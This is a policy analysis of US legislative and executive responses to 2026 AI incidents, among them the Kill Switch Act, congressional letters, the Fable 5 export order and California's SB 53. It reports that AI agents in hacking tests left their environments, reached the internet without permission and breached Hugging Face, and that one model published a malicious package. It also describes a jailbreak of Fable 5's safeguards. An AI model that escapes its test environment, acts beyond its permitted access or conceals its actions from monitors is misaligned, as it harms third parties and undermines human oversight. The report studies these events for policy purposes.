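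The Hugging Face breach fits this definition fairly well, since it was sudden, it suggested that worse could follow, and the victim announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. It fits least well on harm, because nobody was hurt. Anthropic's July incidents fit less well, because Anthropic chose the day everyone found out and did not name the three organisations, so the public could not see who had suffered. On Birkland's account, attention should therefore surge after Hugging Face, and each later disclosure should draw a weaker response as breaches come to seem less rare.

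John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives events a smaller role, since Kingdon thought a crisis seldom gets an issue onto the agenda by itself. He describes three mostly independent processes: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A law becomes likely during the brief periods when all three favour it. Advocates often have a proposal ready long before then and attach it to whatever problem has caught people's attention.

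Both accounts predict speeches and letters after a breach, but they differ more on what the bills will contain. If lawmakers learn from an event, the provisions they write afterwards should address what went wrong. If they mostly attach old proposals to new problems, the first bills will repeat proposals that predate the event and may not address it well.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face reported an intruder and eight days before OpenAI admitted that the intruder was its own. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23.

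The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company running the system offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

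Companies would have 15 days from learning of a "covered incident" to report it to the Secretary. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

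After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

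Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than either maximum. In setting a fine, the Secretary would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation, which gives companies some reason to report their own violations. But the bill exempts the non-public information they submit from freedom of information laws, so the public might still not learn about the violations.

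All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in this kind of test, so OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report it. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have claimed that exception instead.

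The model behind most of the attack might also have fallen outside the bill because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never offered to anyone, so it had no outside users or revenue. The bill would let the Secretary change the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation, but not the definition of an incident. The agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September was in training, which is not obviously testing, so that episode might have counted as an incident if the model had been a covered system.

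In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as an answer to problems caused by two recent incidents, the Hugging Face breach and the government's June shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for which it "awkwardly" used an export law. Only the shutdown came before the bill's July 13 draft. The bill also addresses the shutdown more directly, since it would give the government the clear shutdown power it lacked.

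News reports made the breach look more like the cause of the bill. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article reproduced by Lieu's office, says the two congressmen introduced the bill "in light of" OpenAI's admission. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) more cautiously reported that the bill came days after the admission.

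The breach does not seem to have changed the bill's main provisions either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes an introduced version with the same thresholds, penalties and testing exception as the draft. The sponsors had two days after OpenAI's post to narrow the exception, which is very little time to renegotiate a bipartisan text, but the exception was still there more than four months later.

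The two-day gap suggests that the breach may have affected when the bill appeared, but members of Congress also introduce many bills just before their summer recess, which usually starts around the end of July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing and voluntary incident reporting on July 21, the day of OpenAI's post. He is very unlikely to have written it in response. To show that the breach sped up the Kill Switch Act, one would need to know what date Lieu had planned before July 21.

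So far this is much closer to Kingdon's account. The sponsors already had a proposal ready when the event happened, and they cited the event to support it even though the proposal's text excluded it.

### Letters to the labs

Congress can also ask questions, which takes far less agreement than passing a law. On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack as it happened, and that safeguards can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack.

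A Senate letter from August (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) took up that second point. Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because leading American models kept refusing to help. The letter used this to argue that unpredictable government restrictions, and labs overreacting to them, could push customers towards Chinese AI. The same break-in was thus used to argue for a shutdown power and to warn about how the government was using the power it already had.

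The most detailed questions came on August 10 from House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California. Twenty-nine members signed their letter to OpenAI, which contains 23 numbered questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked for the logs, the exact task prompt, the number of times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and a list of any similar incidents. They also asked whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests, as Reuters had reported.

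Twenty-two members signed the letter to Anthropic, which contained 17 questions. In the sharpest, they challenged Anthropic's claim of an operational failure, which rested largely on Claude's written reasoning. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning doesn't reliably show why a model acts as it does. They asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way, such as by re-running the incidents under changed conditions.

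Anthropic replied on August 24, the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. Casar published his objections to both replies on September 2, and the account of what the companies left out comes from him.

OpenAI had mostly referred Casar to material already public, including its Black Hat talk and the reviews by METR and Redwood. His reply to the company (Casar, 2026) lists nine groups of questions that remained open. OpenAI had not released the logs or the prompt, and had not said whether it had told the police or any government agency. A footnote about the number of unauthorised connections mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. By then OpenAI also knew about the Australian breaches but had not yet made them public.

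OpenAI let its tests continue after a warning on June 27, but after another on July 5 it stopped its hacking tests for about two days. Casar unfairly wrote that the company had let the tests continue both times.

Anthropic wrote that it had run follow-up experiments on the models' beliefs, but Casar (2026) complained that it reported almost no results. He listed other gaps, including that Anthropic had not said whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. There had already been a fourth, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

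The same month, Anthropic published the experiments' results and largely withdrew the claim the members had challenged. The letter may have contributed, since it had asked for this kind of test. But Anthropic also had other reasons to check, because METR was due to review the incidents and AISI was running its own replays.

Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full. He could not compel them to, because the majority party controls subpoenas in the House and the Democrats were in the minority. Nineteen Democrats had also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, on August 10 for open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Their letter (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) was less accurate than the one to Anthropic. They described Claude as having "left the testing environment", though the letter to the company had mentioned the open internet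 connection. In September Johnson told NBC that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

These letters are the best evidence that the disclosures directly affected what lawmakers did. The signatories cite the incidents as their reason for writing and quote the labs' posts, and they could not have asked several of their questions without the disclosures. The effect was narrow, though. Twenty-nine members is about 7 per cent of the House, and Ogles was the only Republican among the House members who signed these letters.

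### The broader bills

The breach does seem to have prompted one later bill. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would have the federal standards agency write guidance on how organisations can track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Such guidance could help a company like Hugging Face recognise an intruder, but it would do less about a lab that fails to watch its own tests.

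The three bills with the most ambitious plans for regulating advanced AI are less directly connected to the breaches. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. They introduced it as a separate bill on July 23, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office with July 21 in its file name, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place further duties on companies that spend more on development. Companies would have to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo outside review, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

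An earlier announcement about a model's abilities, not its misbehaviour, probably mattered more to this bill than the breaches did. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the AI debate, including inside the Trump administration, to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. A revision that Trahan outlined on November 19 would let states keep stronger laws. The breaches may have made weakening state rules harder to defend, but the Democrats had also won both houses of Congress on November 3 and no longer needed to concede as much.

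Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill need not conflict with the August letter, which objected to a "black-box" process, because a licensing law could make its criteria public. A release requirement would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype.

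The SAFE AI Act fits the breaches better. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which could cover a prototype like OpenAI's. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face.

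The summer's events may have influenced those two provisions, which are what Birkland's account would predict in a bill written after a breach. But researchers had proposed both ideas long before 2026, and the draft also allows the government to limit how fast a company's models improve, which responds to a different debate. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to their statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

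| Bill | Earliest known version (2026) | Main power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | June 4, within a larger draft | Outside review of developers; suspension in an emergency | Original in committee; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte formally on board |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 13 | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 9 | Guidance on tracking AI agents | Announced |
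| SAFE AI Act | November 19 | Government testing inside labs; limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | December 3 | Approval before release | Introduced |

None of these was law on December 4. The rest of Obernolte and Trahan's draft became 11 bills on less contentious subjects, such as research funding and training. These bills cleared a House committee in July, but by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

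Kingdon's third condition, political will, has changed most since the summer. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends. In the next Congress, his party will control both houses and their subpoena power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey predicting a great many subpoenas. A bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who dismisses warnings about AI, or enough votes to override his veto.

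The breaches explain little of that change. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres on the same day, so many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

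### Whether warning shots produce rules

People who worry about advanced AI often call an incident a *warning shot* if it does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. They hope governments will act on such a warning in time. Casar and colleagues used the idea when they told the Speaker that the breaches could be "the canary in the coal mine".

American history gives this hope some support, although the best-known warnings were rarely small. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed a drug safety law that had been stalled since 1933. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued for some 15 years about liability for oil spills, partly over whether a federal law should override state ones. The same question now divides supporters of the FRONTIER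 Act. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill and let states keep stricter rules.

Thalidomide comes closer to a near miss, at least for the United States. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, but an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. In 1962, news of the birth defects revived a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that had grown out of hearings on drug prices. The resulting law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety. As with the Kill Switch Act, the existing proposal did not quite match the event.

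In each of these cases, people had died, children had been injured or oil had covered a coastline. The AI breaches have caused no comparable harm. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island may be a more encouraging precedent. It released little radiation but led to better training for reactor operators and a new industry body for checking plants. But the nuclear industry already had a regulator with power over every plant, which could act without waiting for Congress. No American agency has that kind of authority over AI labs.

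These examples also make warnings look more effective than they are, because people remember the accidents that led to laws. A near miss can reassure the people who ought to worry. Hot gas damaged the space shuttle's booster seals on several flights before the *Challenger* disaster, but managers came to accept the damage because each shuttle returned safely. In January 1986 the seals failed and seven astronauts died. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement when they let the suspicious run continue in June.

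Waiting for a warning also risks a catastrophe happening before effective rules are in place. Suppose warnings and catastrophes happen independently, and warnings are ten times as common. If every warning led to effective rules, the chance of a catastrophe coming before the rules would be 1 in 11. If only one warning in ten did, the chance would be 1 in 2. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can expect plenty of warnings and still not want to rely on them. The calculation also assumes that people notice the warnings, and Anthropic's victims did not.

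Rules take time to take effect even after they pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though its emergency powers would start almost immediately. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

Some supporters of the Kill Switch Act want Congress to act before a disaster. In a press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting the issue "before a crisis forces the question". The same release cited the Hugging Face breach as proof that the danger was real. The two positions are compatible if one sees the breach as a warning of a crisis still to come.

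The argument for delay is that lawmakers know more after an event than before it. The testing exception supports this to some extent. In early July it must have looked harmless, even helpful, because it meant labs didn't have to report every alarming result from tests designed to produce such results. After the Hugging Face incident, it looks like a serious gap. But Congress can close a gap in an existing bill with one amendment, and Kingdon's account suggests that without a bill ready, it would have had nothing to amend.

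## When governments act on a lab's own warnings

The executive branch can restrict AI models without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Trump administration used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, about a day after hearing of a flaw in one of them. Anthropic had spent the spring warning that models of this class were dangerous, which raised the question of whether its own warnings had led to the order.

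### The Mythos announcement

On April 7, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) summarises the reasons in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to invited partners so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws.

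The announcement also worked as advertising. On the same day, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered the model to selected customers and described it as a "fundamentally new model class" (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

Foreign governments and companies soon wanted access to protect their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

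The longer list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models in June. So part of the government wanted controls before anyone had reported the flaw.

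### A voluntary review

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but cancelled the event. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called Trump beforehand. According to PBS, Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

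The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

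Tech Policy Press notes that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Developers might still find it hard to plan for taking part, because the criteria are secret. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, aicentral points out that a developer could cross the threshold without knowing where it was.

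The order bases review on a model's capabilities, so a lab's report of exceptional hacking ability might bring its model under review, but a report that the model lied to testers would not do so alone. The Mythos announcement probably helped bring about the order. Anthropic says it worked with the government on this approach for about ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work would have begun in late April, soon after the announcement.

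### The export order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a *jailbreak*. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the lab promptly. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the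 next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat.

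The written order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

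The order's legal basis was weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services, which the regulations tie to particular countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied the rule to the whole world. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that this left the public unable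 to tell what the threat was or whether other companies' models posed it too.

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour and did not defeat the safeguards in general. According to Anthropic, the flaws the jailbreak had exposed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that if regulators withdrew every model with a weakness of this size, no leading company could release a new one. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

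Anthropic later backed up this objection with tests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one vulnerability, a fact the first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but an outside expert had reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

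### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, and many security experts say no AI company knows how to build them.

The two sides settled for a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that by the company's own figures blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. On June 26, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for more of the Glasswing partners.

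If Anthropic's tests are right, the new filter probably improved safety very little, because attackers could get the same help from other models. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. The agreement mattered more for Anthropic's relations with the government. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

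### Whether Anthropic's warnings caused the order

Sacks argued that a company which calls its model a cyberweapon must accept the consequences. His argument has some merit, because Anthropic had told the public that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release without strong protection. By its own account, a hole in that protection was a cause for concern. An administration official gave Axios a similar reason for leaving rival models alone, saying that they did not reach the threshold Mythos had set.

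Critics replied that the order punished candour. They argued that if other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do, then Anthropic had lost its product because it had described the danger and its competitors had not. Officials did leave GPT-5.5 on sale, but they also left Anthropic's older models on sale, including several that produced the same demonstration. Neither hostility to the company nor the ability Amazon demonstrated can explain that choice. Officials were worried about the Mythos class as a whole, and thought the jailbreak might give strangers access to it.

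Their worry came only partly from Anthropic's warnings. Amazon had been a Glasswing partner since April and knew what Mythos could do. The NSA had its own doubts, and Cyber Security News lists NSA reviewers and Amazon executives as sources of the concerns behind the order.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June and Jassy mentioned to the White House, not a disclosure by Anthropic. Both events could still have happened if Anthropic had described Mythos blandly in April. But its warnings most likely made the reaction harsher, since officials might have responded more calmly to a flaw in a model that nobody had called dangerous.

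The complaint from the government side also fits poorly with the critics' reading. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. On this account, Anthropic got into trouble because it took a jailbreak too lightly rather than because it was too frank about its model. The source was anonymous and had reason to justify the order afterwards, but Anthropic confirmed in its statement that it considered the problem minor.

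The Decoder saw the order as part of a larger government effort to assert control over AI and restrict other countries' access to it. That would explain why the order covered allies, but it is harder to reconcile with the decision 18 days later to restore access for almost everyone.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next release offers a partial comparison. On June 25, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

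OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, on June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations got access. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans beforehand and was starting small "at their request". Fortune (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which OpenAI called voluntary, with the order that Anthropic had to obey.

The limits lasted 13 days, until OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration had approved a broad release. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 supports the official's legal claim. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening. After the June 12 order, one person told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime",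 because companies would not risk defying the White House.

Two weeks later, officials restricted an OpenAI model over general security concerns, which weakens the idea that the government singled out Anthropic for its warnings. But officials sent OpenAI a request in advance, whereas they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after launch, when customers already depended on the product. The framework for reviews was also further along by the time of the OpenAI request, and the administration may have learned from its mistakes with Fable.

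Neither company's review covered how the lab used its models privately. The hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack used Sol, and agents in those tests got online the day before Sol's public release. An official checking what the public might do with Sol would have had no particular reason to look at those tests.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the export order arrived. The dispute was over a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the government would stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, a designation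 it had never before applied to an American business.

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026) and struck it down on August 27. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond, and exceeded its authority.

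The government's own records damaged its case the most. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes a four-page memo that was the entire justification for the designation, although officials wrote it after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. In the memo, they wrongly assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after the Pentagon had installed them, a claim the government later dropped. They also raised Anthropic's risk level because of its dealings with the press, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

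Lin found another contradiction in the government's interest in Mythos. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* quotes her as saying that officials were still discussing using it "in an array of sensitive contexts", which made little sense if they feared Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

On September 25, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case required a risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case also covered anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now use the label against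 any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

The majority also found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. The Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public warnings about AI and acted only when the contract talks broke down. The memo about the press gave Lin more direct evidence of motive, but the speech she considered was Anthropic's criticism of the government's position in those talks. Neither court found that anyone had punished the company for warning that its models might be dangerous.

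Anthropic's openness did hurt it in a different way, because the court's majority relied on what it called the company's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Labs publish this kind of information to reassure people that a model will refuse to do harm, but the judges used it as evidence that Anthropic could limit what the military did.

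Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A brief against the request points to the company's statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The administration also opposed the request on November 18. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

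### What another lab might learn

Saying less about their models would not protect labs much, because partners and customers test models too, and under the June order the NSA can measure a model's hacking ability itself if the developer takes part. Advance notice does not guarantee protection either, since Anthropic had told the government about Fable before the launch.

A lab could protect itself better by describing danger precisely. In April, Anthropic explained how far Mythos surpassed other models, and in June it had to argue that this jailbreak had revealed no unusual capabilities. Both claims can be true, but Anthropic ran the supporting comparison in the two weeks after the order, when its products were already offline. If it had already published a list of the things only Mythos could do, with older models' test results alongside, officials could have checked within hours whether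 Amazon had unlocked any of them.

Settling in advance which failures are serious also helps. Anthropic had written at Fable's launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, but the industry had no agreed way of ranking them. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could discover the method. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. A government in a hurry might not trust the scheme, because Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have models of their own to sell or host.

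Pausing Fable for a day or two while engineers checked the report might have been less damaging than losing it for 18 days. But if a lab paused its model after every report, competitors could easily interrupt its business by submitting reports.

The public would be worst off if a lab briefed officials privately and described its models blandly to everyone else. The government would stay informed, but outside researchers and the companies most likely to be attacked would know less. OpenAI's smoother launch might encourage labs to do this.

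A month after the government lifted the controls, Anthropic still chose to disclose the break-ins that occurred during its own tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that did far more harm than anything described in the published accounts of Amazon's jailbreak.

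## Laws that require labs to report incidents

Anthropic chose to publish its break-ins, as OpenAI had. Both companies are based in California, where a law called SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state since January 1, 2026. But on August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency that receives the reports, told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

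### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about any *critical safety incident*, which the law defines as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
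- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

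The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

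These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and from January 1, 2027 it must produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined information. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies build models this large. For example, if a summary mentioned agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, readers would know which lab was involved.

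Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

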